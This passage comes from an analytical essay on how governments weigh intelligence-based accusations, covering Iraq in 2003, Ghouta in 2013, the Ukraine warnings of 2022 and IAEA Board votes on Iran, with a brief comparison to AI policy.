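D < (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to p < 1 − D / W

If D is a tenth of W, a government should prefer immediate war only if it is more than 90% sure of the accusation. A government that thought it 80% likely that Iraq was hiding weapons, not an unusual view in March 2003, could still have had good grounds to reject the draft resolution.

This argument depends on the inspectors being able to settle the matter, which the Americans disputed. John Negroponte, their ambassador, told the Council on 19 March that no realistic programme of inspection was possible while Iraq failed to cooperate fully. Cameroon's ambassador partly agreed, saying that UNMOVIC's work plan would have been a good basis but that he did not see how the inspectors could have finished without Iraq's active help. Mexico's ambassador was sure that they could have. On the three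 claims that mattered most, though, the inspectors had needed little help from Iraq. They had identified the Niger papers as forgeries through desk research, used factory visits and records to explain the tubes, and found a wall blocking the route that Curveball said the trailers used.

The six governments' motives remain uncertain, because asking for more inspections was what a careful judge of the evidence would have done, and it also let them avoid offending anyone for a few more weeks. The draft was never put to a vote, which makes the two motives even harder to tell apart. Lagos has since said that he told Bush by telephone that Chile would not support the draft, which fits what Blair's team recalled. The other five governments never had to commit themselves, as a vote on 17 March would have forced them to do.

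## Trust after Iraq: Syria in 2013 and Ukraine in 2022

Search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq after the invasion. For *A Year After Iraq War* (2004), the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed almost 7,800 people in nine countries in February and March 2004. It asked whether American and British leaders, in their claims about Iraq's weapons, had mostly "lied to provide a reason for invading Iraq" or had been misinformed by bad intelligence.

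| Country | Sample | Leaders mostly lied | Favourable view of the US, 2002 | Favourable view of the US, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 504 | 82% | 63% | 37% |
| Germany | 500 | 69% | 61% | 38% |
| Jordan | 1,000 | 69% | 25% | 5% |
| Turkey | 1,017 | 66% | 30% | 30% |
| Russia | 1,002 | 61% | 61% | 47% |
| Pakistan (mostly urban) | 1,242 | 61% | 10% | 21% |
| Morocco (urban) | 1,000 | 48% | No figure | 27% |
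| Britain | 500 | 41% | 75% | 58% |
| United States | 1,000 | 31% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

In each of the eight foreign countries, at least half the people interviewed also said the war had left them less confident that the United States was trustworthy. The share was 82% in Germany, 78% in France and 58% in Britain.

Popularity and credibility did not move together. By 2004 the United States was as popular in Turkey as in 2002, and about twice as popular in Pakistan, yet more than 60% of people in both countries thought its leaders had lied. However, Pew surveyed the public and did not ask about intelligence services. Its trust question also relied on people's own accounts of how the war had changed their minds, and anger may have coloured their answers.

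A government that receives the next accusation has reason to care whether the accuser lied last time or was honestly misinformed. If it lied, its later accusations deserve little weight whenever it has something to gain. If it was misinformed, all its claims lose some weight until it repairs its methods, which it can do partly in public. Britain changed how it assessed intelligence after Lord Butler's review, and ten years after the invasion of Iraq the government had to persuade parliament that the changes were enough.

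### Three assessments of Ghouta

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying nerve agent hit Ghouta, a belt of opposition-held suburbs around Damascus. The Syrian government and the rebels blamed each other. Within two weeks Britain, the United States and France each published an assessment blaming President Bashar al-Assad's government.

| Government | Published | Deaths | Confidence that the regime was responsible | Main evidence described |
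|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 29 August | At least 350 | "Highly likely" | Videos, earlier attacks, the rebels' lack of chemical weapons, some intelligence |
| United States | 30 August | 1,429 | "High confidence" | Satellite detection of launches, an intercept, signs of preparation, videos, medical accounts |
| France | 2 September | At least 281, perhaps 1,500 | No level stated | Videos, a simulation, samples from earlier attacks, Syria's known stocks |

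The American summary was the most specific. The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013) described chemical-weapons personnel working near a mixing site for three days before the attack. Satellites had detected rocket launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first reports of gas on social media. American agencies had also intercepted a senior official who confirmed the use of chemical weapons and worried about what UN inspectors would find. The administration gave the classified version to Congress and "key international partners". Other governments had only the summary. Reuters' *In shadow of Iraq, US has high confidence Syria carried out chemical attack* (2013) pointed out that it contained no clear evidence that Assad had personally ordered the attack and no physiological evidence of what killed the victims.

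Britain's case relied on ruling out other culprits. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which agrees assessments on behalf of the British intelligence agencies, judged that Syria had already used chemical weapons 14 times and that no rebel group could have mounted an attack of this size. In the committee's *Syria* (2013), its chairman, Jon Day, told the prime minister that there was a "limited but growing body of intelligence" pointing to the regime. The committee was less sure of the motive, and the sceptics' best public argument was that it could see no obvious reason for Assad to escalate while a UN inspection team was in Damascus.

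The agreement of three governments was weaker evidence than it looked, because they had not worked separately. Day wrote that his committee had worked in concert with the Americans. The Trench's *We All Fall Down Part 1*, a comparison by the chemical-weapons specialist Jean Pascal Zanders, traced much of the medical evidence in all three documents to one press statement by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The charity had reported that three hospitals took in about 3,600 patients in under three hours and that 355 of them died. It protested that governments should not treat its statement as a substitute for the UN investigation. Zanders also noted that Washington did not explain how it reached its very exact death toll, which was five times the number of bodies French analysts had counted on video.

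The differing death estimates did little to weaken the case against Assad. The assessments also drew on some separate evidence, since the French had tested samples from two earlier attacks and the Americans had the intercept. A dependent state could reasonably have counted the three assessments as more than one independent source but fewer than three.

### The vote of 29 August

British MPs debated the accusation on the day the Joint Intelligence Committee's letter came out. Much like a dependent state, most of them had a short summary of the intelligence but not the intelligence itself, which only ministers and officials had seen. The government's motion accepted that military action might be necessary, but required the UN inspectors to report and the Commons to vote again before British forces took part.

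According to the official record of the debate, Hansard's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), Prime Minister David Cameron told MPs that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. He tried to build a case that did not depend on trust in secret evidence, saying that anyone could watch the videos and that nobody seriously doubted the attack had happened. He denied having a decisive piece of intelligence that the world would not see. When an MP asked whether parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members had clearance, could examine the secret material, Cameron said he would consider it but warned against treating intelligence reports as "some sort of quasi-religious cult".

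Jack Straw, who had been foreign secretary in 2003, said the intelligence failure over Iraq had raised the bar for military action, but he thought Assad's government was probably responsible for the chemical attack. His main objection was that Cameron had not explained what air strikes would achieve or what would follow if they failed. Others asked about escalation, refugees and the effect on peace talks. One Conservative asked why Assad would have done something so illogical.

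The Labour leader, Ed Miliband, asked for "compelling evidence" of the regime's guilt and insisted that evidence should come before decision. His amendment was otherwise largely similar to the government's motion. MPs rejected the amendment by 332 to 220 and the motion by 285 to 272, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013). Britain stayed out of any American-led strike, which Al-Bab's *Syria* (2013), a commentary published the next day, called a second green light for Assad.

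MPs voted one day before the White House published its assessment, and before British government scientists had finished testing cloth and soil from Ghouta. Cameron announced the following week that the scientists had found sarin, a nerve agent. Waiting a few days would have given MPs better evidence, but it would not have answered Straw's question about the purpose of the strikes.

### What the UN mission could say

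The UN team in Damascus, led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, had arrived on 18 August to investigate earlier allegations. It visited the Ghouta sites between 26 and 29 August, under daily ceasefires and after a sniper had fired on its convoy. In seven and a half hours there, the inspectors took 30 environmental samples, selected 36 patients for examination, and collected blood, urine and hair samples from 34 of them.

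The inspectors also kept a record that outsiders could audit. They sealed the samples, documented every transfer and handed them over in Rotterdam in front of Syrian representatives. Laboratories designated by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the global ban, analysed them. On 16 September the United Nations (2013) published the mission's conclusion that there was "clear and convincing evidence" of surface-to-surface rockets containing sarin. None of the three national assessments had given readers a comparable way to check how the evidence was collected.

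The UN mission had no authority to investigate who was responsible for the chemical attack in Syria, as Global Issues' *U.N. Team Confirms Syria Chemical Attack but Not Culpability* (2013) reported. But this neutral body published measurements that outsiders could use to debate the question openly. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, used the angles at which two rockets had struck to trace their paths to a Syrian army base. Other analysts later calculated that the larger type of rocket could not have flown that far.

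The mission's final report in December is a useful check on the accusers' claims. In the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), Sellström's team listed 16 allegations. It had enough credible information to investigate seven, and concluded that chemical weapons had been used in five. All nine allegations it set aside came from France, Britain, the United States or Qatar. Britain had claimed the highest possible certainty about 14 earlier attacks it had alleged, but it did not give the inspectors enough information to investigate most of the cases it had reported, though those attacks may still have happened.

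Syria itself had reported three of the five confirmed incidents, saying that its soldiers were among the victims and blaming the rebels for at least one. On its own, this weakened the American and British claim that only the regime had used such weapons. Early in 2014 a separate UN commission of inquiry on human rights found that the agents used in one of the three, at Khan al-Asal, bore the same hallmarks as those used at Ghouta, and that the Ghouta attackers probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile. In 2023 French judges issued arrest warrants for Assad and three associates over the August 2013 attacks, according to Civil Rights Defenders' *QA in French on Arrest Warrants Issued for Syrias President al Assad* (2023). No court has tried him, but the evidence that emerged after the vote mostly strengthened the accusation.

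### The warnings about Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021 American and British intelligence concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. William Burns, the CIA director, went to Moscow in early November to tell the Russians that Washington knew what they were planning. The BBC's *Ukraine* describes the trip as deliberately public. Over the next three months the two governments briefed allies privately and published estimates of troop numbers and details of alleged plots, including staged attacks that Russia could use as a pretext.

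Publishing so much carried risks. Douglas London, a former CIA officer quoted in *Operation Overshare* (Harper's, 2022), warned that adversaries adapt when they learn what their enemy can see. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, warned that false alarms could make later warnings harder to believe. American officials had told allies that the attack could come on 16 February, but no invasion came that day. On 17 February Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, acknowledged to the Security Council that people remembered earlier intelligence that had proved wrong. He said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. Russia invaded a week later.

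Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), a reprint of a *Guardian* investigation based on more than 100 interviews, recounts how European services refused to believe the warning of a Russian invasion. France and Germany were the most prominent doubters. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, did not deny the threat but repeatedly complained that the public warnings spread panic and helped Moscow.

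### Doubting the source and doubting the conclusion

A government could reject the American warning of a Russian invasion either because it distrusted American intelligence or because it accepted the reports of a troop buildup but read Russian intentions differently. Commercial satellite companies sold pictures of the Russian camps, so governments did not need to trust the CIA about the buildup. But a country trying to frighten its neighbour into concessions also has to move real troops, so the pictures could not show whether Vladimir Putin meant to invade.

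Suppose a government puts the chance of a full Russian invasion at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, before the build-up. A build-up of this size is twice as likely if Russia means to invade, so the odds rise to 2 to 19. American officials then report that they have seen the invasion plan. A government that trusts them might consider this report 10 times as likely if Russia means to invade, which raises the odds to 20 to 19, or a 51% chance. If it doubts them and considers the report only twice as likely, the odds rise to 4 to 19, or a 17% chance.

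A second government trusts the Americans completely but initially gave a full invasion only a 1% chance. Its odds go from 1:99 to 2:99 and then to 20:99, which is also 17%. Showing the original intercepts might persuade the first government, which trusts the Americans less, but the second already believes they are genuine and needs a reason to think Putin would take such a gamble.

Officials' later statements mostly resemble the second government's position. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right. French services had thought that conquering Ukraine would take a monstrous toll on Russia and that Putin had other options. France's head of military intelligence left his post later that month. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the German president, who had spent years as foreign minister trying to build ties with Moscow,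 admitted that he had not expected Putin to accept his country's ruin for imperial ambition. NDTV's *Invasion They Saw Coming* summarises a broader European view that a full-scale war could not happen on the continent in the 21st century.

Officials have an incentive to describe their mistake in this way, because it is less awkward to admit misjudging Putin than distrusting an ally. Still, the French were right that the invasion would be enormously costly. They wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation. The CIA and MI6 predicted his decision correctly, although they also expected Russia to win quickly. A state that accepted their whole assessment would have been ready for the invasion but might have seen little point in arming Ukraine. One service's reports can therefore deserve different levels of belief, because learning an army's orders and predicting a battle take different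 skills.

### What each mistake cost

Poland relied on American claims in 2003. It sent troops to Iraq, ran one of the occupation zones and lost more than twenty soldiers. In March 2004 its president, Aleksander Kwaśniewski, said that his allies had misled Poland about Iraq's weapons, though he still defended removing Saddam Hussein. Pew Research Center found that the share of people in Britain who thought the war was the right decision fell from 61% in May 2003 to 43% in March 2004.

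Ukraine suffered far more for its disbelief, or at least for not acting on the warning in public. It declared a state of emergency on 23 February 2022 and ordered a general mobilisation only after the invasion began. Russian troops captured Kherson, a regional capital in the south, within about a week. Earlier mobilisation might have slowed them, but nobody can show by how much. Zelensky later told *The Washington Post* that warning the public the previous autumn would have cost the economy $7 billion a month and made the country easier to conquer.

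His argument has some force against a public alarm, but less against measures that few people would notice, such as moving ammunition, preparing bridges for demolition and deciding who would command each sector. Those steps do little harm if the warning turns out to be false, so they make sense at a much lower probability of attack than a general mobilisation does. Poland had no such range of choices once the invasion of Iraq was under way, but before then it could have waited for the inspections with little to lose.

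### Was it Iraq?

Iraq might explain both episodes. The link is explicit in the Commons debate on Syria, where Cameron and Straw both made it. Cameron also said he had promised MPs a UN process and a second vote because of Iraq.

But Parliament had approved air strikes in Libya in 2011, eight years after the invasion of Iraq, and Straw cited that vote as proof that the country had not become pacifist. Libya involved no disputed secret evidence and had Security Council approval. It also gave MPs a new reason for caution, since one former minister complained that the mission there had expanded after it began. Cameron mentioned public war-weariness and hard economic times. Party rivalry clearly mattered too, as each side voted down the other's text even though one senior Liberal Democrat saw no difference in substance between them. The Syria motion would have passed if seven MPs had switched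 sides, so almost any of these influences could have been decisive. Iraq seems to have made MPs less willing to fight and more insistent on procedure, but it did not persuade many of them that Assad was innocent.

The memory of Iraq is a weaker explanation for the doubts about Ukraine. If it had been the main cause, Britain should have been among the doubters, since its own intelligence had failed badly in 2003, but Britain was issuing the warnings. Ukraine had sent troops to the coalition in Iraq, and Zelensky's public objections were mostly about panic and money. France and Germany fit the explanation better. They had opposed the war and been proved right, and their publics lost the most confidence in American trustworthiness. But they also had large intelligence services of their own, close contacts in Moscow and, in Germany's case, a gas pipeline that an invasion would ruin. Two cases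 are too few to separate these causes, and Burkhard's account does not depend on Iraq.

### The comparison in AI policy

*Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum whose writer disclaims expertise, is mainly about political opportunity. The attacks of September 2001 had little to do with Iraq, but they gave power to officials who already wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. A serious AI accident could likewise strengthen whichever faction had a plan ready, even if the plan did not address the accident. One commenter saw the same pattern after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, which in the commenter's view strengthened the case for chip export controls but probably helped the people who opposed them.

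A government that receives an accusation against an AI laboratory can use this advice to check whether the accuser already wanted that laboratory stopped before the evidence appeared, and whether the evidence supports a halt or some smaller measure. The essay also blames people outside the Bush administration for deferring too much to classified evidence. Many in Washington did, but the six undecided Council members, who had less access to the secrets, did not defer.

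The comparison is weaker in other respects. A country can lift a mistaken halt on AI training after a few months, while nobody could undo the invasion of Iraq, so a halt should require less certainty than a war. Delay may also do more harm. Blix wanted months to finish his inspections, and AI systems can become much better at cyberattacks in that time. By the end of an inspection that long, the developer could have already replaced the model being inspected.

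Using Iraq as the standard example also encourages too much disbelief. The American claims about uranium from Niger and aluminium tubes did not hold up when inspectors examined the papers and the factory. But a foreign ministry that remembered only 2003 would have dismissed the 2022 warning that Russia would invade Ukraine, which was correct even though it included a date that passed without an attack. A ministry that remembered only 2022 might accept the next false claim.

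## Iran's nuclear file: intelligence from a few states and votes by all

In Iraq and Syria, UN inspectors could tell states that relied on others for intelligence things that the accusers had not told them. Inspectors from the IAEA, the UN nuclear agency, have done the same in Iran, but some of what they know about Iran's past weapons research came from foreign intelligence services. Since 2005, governments with no sources of their own in Iran have repeatedly voted on reports that combine the inspectors' own findings with this foreign intelligence.

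### How the Agency reaches a finding

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the Agency and let it check those declarations. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the material there, review camera footage, and wipe surfaces with cloths that laboratories test for uranium particles. The Director General, who heads the Agency's staff, reports the results to a 35-state Board of Governors. The outgoing Board chooses 13 of those states, mainly for their advanced nuclear industries, and the full membership elects the other 22 by region.

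Under the Agency's Statute, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), inspectors report what they regard as a state's non-compliance with its agreement, and the Board decides whether it has occurred and, if so, reports it to the UN Security Council. Iran's safeguards agreement also lets the Board go to the Security Council on the weaker ground that the Agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. A refusal to open a building can therefore count against Iran even if the building is empty.

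Each Board member has one vote, and a simple majority decides such questions. Abstentions do not count, and members that fall too far behind on their dues cannot vote. The Board prefers consensus. Rediff, an Indian news site, reported in 2005 that the Board had voted only twice in the previous two decades, both times over North Korea.

The Statute has always invited members to hand over information they think would help the Agency. The secretariat made little use of such information until 1991, when inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden from them. In February 1993 officials showed every member of the Board American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The material on Iran was harder to show.

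### The alleged studies

In 2005 the United States gave the Agency documents that American officials said had come from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The documents ran to more than a thousand pages, mostly electronic, and the Agency came to call their contents the "alleged studies". They described a process for converting uranium into a compound known as green salt, tests of fast and precise detonators, and a redesign of the nose cone of the Shahab-3 missile to carry what the Agency's experts thought was probably a nuclear payload. By 2011 more than ten member states had added purchasing records, travel details and financial papers.

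The Agency could check some of this itself. Iran confirmed that many of the people, places and organisations in the documents were real. It also confirmed that it had worked on the detonators, but said the work was for civilian and conventional military uses. Inspectors had also seen a paper in Iran's possession on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape with little use outside a bomb. The paper came from the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan.

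The Agency went furthest in checking a claim about a foreign explosives expert. Three separate lines of evidence, including an interview with him, made it close to certain that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. But the official purpose of his stay was to help Iran make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives, and the Agency relied on a member state for the information that he had earlier worked in a nuclear-weapon programme. It could only infer why he was there.

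Iran saw only part of the evidence against it. In 2008 the IAEA showed Iranian officials a selection of documents but could not give them copies of many, because the suppliers had not agreed. It could not show them some of the missile papers because it had been allowed to see those papers but not keep them. Iran's 117-page reply focused on defects of form, and its envoys complained that the papers lacked official seals and secrecy markings. The objection was fair. The IAEA was able to expose the Niger forgeries in 2003 because it had copies to examine.

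Board members saw less of the evidence than the secretariat did. In February 2008 Olli Heinonen, who ran the inspections, showed diplomats excerpts at a closed briefing. The staff who had read everything disagreed about what it proved. In September 2009 the Agency stated publicly that it had no concrete proof of a weapons programme in Iran, past or present. Weeks later an internal paper leaked, in which safeguards staff judged that Iran knew enough to design and build a workable bomb. A government without its own intelligence could have quoted either the statement or the paper.

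Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei as Director General, published the evidence in an annex to his report of November 2011. He judged it credible overall. He said Iran had carried out work relevant to a nuclear explosive in a structured programme until the end of 2003, and that some of the work might still be going on. That month the Board voted 32 to 2 to express deep concern, with Russia and China in favour.

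The Agency's final assessment, in December 2015, was more limited. It concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort on work relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003 and had done some of this work afterwards, but had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009, or that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it. The green-salt design was technically flawed and worse than what Iran already used in its declared plants. The states that supplied the intelligence were broadly right about the past, but the assessment did not support the suspicion that work was continuing in 2011. American intelligence agencies had already judged in 2007 that Iran stopped its weapons programme in 2003.

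In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear papers from a Tehran warehouse. That September Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, named another site at Turquzabad, on the edge of the city. Agency inspectors took samples there early in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Israel pointed out three such sites in all, and the Agency judged Iran's explanations "technically not credible". These tips held up much better than the ones that sent Blix's teams around Iraq. They were specific enough that inspectors could have disproved them, and the Agency collected the particles itself and analysed them in its own network of laboratories.

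### The Non-Aligned Movement's objections

The Non-Aligned Movement is a group of about 120 mostly developing states, formed during the Cold War by countries that joined neither bloc. Its members usually hold more than a third of the Board's seats. While the Agency was investigating the alleged studies, the movement issued joint statements asking the suppliers to let the Agency give Iran all the documents, and said that withholding them obstructed the investigation. ElBaradei had made much the same request. The movement also wanted the Director General's reports to cover only technical facts and Iran's obligations under its safeguards agreement.

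From about 2012, many of the same states, along with Russia, objected to how the Agency planned inspections. The Agency used to inspect every declared plant of a given type in much the same way. Under its "state-level concept", it considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole and focuses on the most plausible ways that country could get a bomb. Critics feared that intelligence from hostile governments would influence the plans, and that a state could face closer inspections because it had powerful enemies.

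The Agency replied in papers to the Board in 2013 and 2014. It listed six factors that could differ from state to state. They included the type of safeguards agreement, the country's nuclear plants and technical ability, and how well it cooperates, but not politics. The Agency also promised to assess any outside information before relying on it, and said that the concept gave inspectors no new legal rights.

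Checking every tip removes the false ones, but it cannot supply the tips that nobody chose to send about a friend. The few governments that collect such intelligence naturally collect it on their adversaries, so the Agency may treat each file correctly and still investigate a lopsided set of countries. However, if the Agency had ignored such tips, it would not have sampled Turquzabad, and routine inspections can miss hidden work, as they did in Iraq.

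### Six votes

The Board votes behind closed doors, and the lists of how each country voted come from diplomats who talk to reporters. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005) described the 2005 list as a leak. Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005) and *IAEA* (2006) give the lists for those two years, and *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025), from an Armenian news site, gives the one for June 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* names the countries that voted against the resolution that November, and Reuters (2026) names the opponents in June 2026. *伊朗批评国际原子能机构理事会通过的伊核决议* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, names five of the eight states that abstained in September 2026.

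| Date and subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005: finding of non-compliance | 22: Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Ecuador, France, Germany, Ghana, Hungary, India, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Peru, Poland, Portugal, Singapore, Slovakia, South Korea, Sweden, US | 1: Venezuela | 12: Algeria, Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa, Sri Lanka, Tunisia, Vietnam, Yemen |
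| 4 February 2006: report to the Security Council | 27: Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Ecuador, France, Germany, Ghana, India, Japan, Portugal, Singapore, Slovakia, South Korea, Sweden, US (all for in September 2005); Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka, Yemen (abstained then); Colombia, Egypt, Greece, Norway, Slovenia (not on the Board then) | 3: Cuba, Syria, Venezuela | 5: Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya, South Africa |
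| 12 June 2025: finding of non-compliance | 19: Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Colombia, Ecuador, France, Georgia, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Morocco, Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Ukraine, US | 3: Burkina Faso, China, Russia | 11: Algeria, Armenia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Thailand |
| 20 November 2025: demand for access and information | 19 | 3: China, Niger, Russia | 12 |
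| 10 June 2026: demand to declare uranium stocks | 21 | 3: China, Niger, Russia | 10 |
| 9 September 2026: report to the Security Council | 23 | 3: China, Niger, Russia | 8, including Brazil, Egypt, India, South Africa, Thailand |

Venezuela could not vote in any of the four recent rounds, nor Paraguay in June 2025.

No NATO member opposed or abstained in the three votes with full lists. The other states' votes divide fairly well by membership of the Non-Aligned Movement. The last row below is partly calculated. Russia, China and Brazil did not back the referral, which left only 16 voting members outside the movement that could have, so at least seven of the 23 votes in favour came from inside it.

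| Vote | Movement members (for, against, abstained) | All others (for, against, abstained) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 5, 1, 8 | 17, 0, 4 |
| February 2006 | 8, 3, 5 | 19, 0, 0 |
| June 2025 | 3, 1, 9 | 16, 2, 2 |
| September 2026 | At least 7, 1, at most 7 | At most 16, 2, at least 1 |

Alignment does not explain every vote. Thailand has a defence treaty with the United States but abstained in 2025 and 2026. Colombia, Ecuador and Morocco belong to the Non-Aligned Movement and voted for the finding of June 2025, though all three have close security ties to Washington. Ghana voted yes twice in the 2000s and abstained in June 2025.

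Support for resolutions on Iran has also fallen quickly. In June 2022 the Board censured Iran for failing to explain the uranium traces. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported that only India, Pakistan and Libya abstained and Russia and China opposed, which leaves 30 in favour. By June 2024 support was down to 20, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024), and that November it was 19. Some of the fall must come from rotation, because about a third of the seats change hands each year. None of it can come from weaker laboratory evidence, because the traces were still there and Iran had still not explained them.

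### What aid and alliance can buy

India is the best-documented case of pressure. In July 2005 India and the United States reached an outline agreement on civil nuclear trade, which Congress had to approve. India voted with Washington on Iran that September. In January 2006 the American ambassador in Delhi said publicly that the deal would die in Congress if India did not vote against Iran, and in February India voted with Washington again. A year later Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official at the time of the votes, said that both had been coerced. India had its own reason to worry, since Iran's centrifuge designs came from Khan's network in Pakistan. But since 2022, long after it obtained the nuclear deal, India has abstained in every Iran vote for which its position is known.

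Economists have measured this sort of influence mostly at the Security Council, where ten of the fifteen members rotate. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker's *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) compared the aid each country received on and off the Council. When a country took a seat, American aid rose by 59% and UN aid by 8%. For a typical developing country, that meant about $16 million extra a year from the United States, or about $45 million in years when the Council faced a major crisis. The extra aid began around the time of election and ended with the term, so the country's needs can't easily explain it.

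Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found a similar pattern in lending. *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009) covered 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that temporary members of the Council received more World Bank projects, although not larger loans. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) examined 314 IMF arrangements with 101 countries and found that Council members got about 30% fewer conditions on their loans.

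All three results show that rich states take account of who holds a seat. They do not show how many votes the money changed, because a donor may be rewarding governments that would have voted its way anyway. The effects are also averages over many countries and years, and sixteen million dollars matters much more to Togo than to Brazil. There is much less data on the IAEA Board, which rarely voted before 2005 and for which the country lists are incomplete. A seat there is also less valuable than one on a body that can authorise war. India stood to gain a change in American law from its vote, which no study of aid budgets would pick up.

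### Reading an abstention

A government that abstains may doubt the evidence, dislike the proposed remedy, or be siding with its bloc. Doubt about the evidence is the weakest explanation for the abstentions in September 2005. The finding rested not on the alleged studies but on enrichment experiments and uranium imports that Iran had concealed for up to 18 years and had since admitted, and that inspectors had largely confirmed. Governments argued mainly about the consequences. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Russia tried to remove the text's automatic referral to the Security Council and abstained when that failed.

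India's yes vote is even harder to read as a belief about the facts. The resolution declared Iran non-compliant, but India's foreign ministry said the same day that India opposed such a declaration. It said India had voted in favour because the text kept the matter at the IAEA for the time being.

The shift in votes in February 2006 also fits a dispute over remedies. Seven of the states that had abstained in September were still on the Board, and five of them (Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen) switched to yes. No state moved the other way. Days earlier, the Security Council's five permanent members had agreed that the Council would take no action until March. The text also now mentioned a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, as Egypt wanted. But the facts had changed too, because Iran had removed the Agency's seals at its Natanz enrichment plant in January.

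The Board did not control what followed its June 2025 finding against Iran, and Israel began bombing the country the next day. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* reports that Iran's envoy has since cited the timing as proof of the sponsors' hidden agenda. The timing does not prove this of the 19 governments that voted for the finding. But a state that accepted the Agency's whole report could still reasonably hesitate to vote for a finding that others might treat as permission to attack. Pakistan and Algeria abstained that June, but three months later they voted in the Security Council to keep sanctions relief for Iran in place. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) lists Russia and China as the only other members that did so.

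The newest votes concern Iran's enriched uranium stockpile rather than old uranium traces. The Agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the attacks, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and since then it has been unable to check where the material is. The June 2026 resolution (IAEA, 2026) notes that the Agency can draw no conclusion about it. Iranian officials reply that the countries now complaining of blocked inspections are the ones that bombed the sites, or their allies. That is a fair criticism of the sponsors, but it doesn't help locate the uranium. On 18 November 2026 the current Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that Iran had still given no information on its declared material, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

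The same 35 states sat on the Board for the votes of November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026, so changes in membership cannot explain why abstentions fell from 12 to 8. If dislike of harsh remedies were the main reason for abstaining, abstentions should have risen, because only the last of the three resolutions referred Iran to the Security Council. But members may have expected the referral to have little effect, since Russia and China were certain to block sanctions. By contrast, the 2006 referral led to six Council resolutions in four years.

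Governments may have lost patience with Iran after another ten months of refusals. But Iran had also attacked the Gulf states and Jordan during that time, and the Security Council condemned the attacks by 13 votes to none (UN News, 2026). Saudi Arabia and Jordan both sit on the IAEA Board. The diplomats who supplied the totals did not say which states had changed sides, so it is unclear whether those states changed their minds about the evidence or were angry about the attacks.

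Abstaining also had little effect on the outcome. If all 11 abstainers had voted no in June 2025, the finding would still have passed by 19 to 14. Each government could therefore use its vote to please a patron, reassure a neighbour or record an objection, and the tally does not show which it did. Some gave reasons, but these are not always informative. *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025), made at the IAEA in November 2025, argued that nothing in the Director General's report called for a resolution. On its face this is an objection to the remedy, but Russia has opposed every Western text on Iran since 2022.

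Showing that a vote was partisan requires a comparable accusation against a state from the other camp, and the closest case is South Korea's. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77%, and had earlier separated a little plutonium. The Board called this a matter of serious concern, but did not find South Korea non-compliant or refer the case to the Security Council. Ten months later it found Iran non-compliant.

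South Korea was an American ally. It had also come forward itself and cooperated fully, and the quantities were tiny, whereas Iran had concealed its enrichment effort until others exposed it. Those differences could justify the different outcomes. Because the Board settled the Korean case without a vote, there are no votes to compare with those on Iran, and any government that treated the two countries differently because of their alliances did not have to do so on the record.

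## The nuclear test ban: a shared network for states without their own sensors

In the Iran case, governments voted on reports about evidence that most of them never saw. By contrast, every member of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, has a right to the raw data from all of the more than 300 monitoring facilities, even if it owns no sensors.

The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is not yet in force. All 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors in the mid-1990s must ratify it first, and nine, including the United States and China, have not. The treaty's 187 signatories already run the network provisionally through a preparatory body in Vienna, which uses the name of the future Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO).

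### What a member can see

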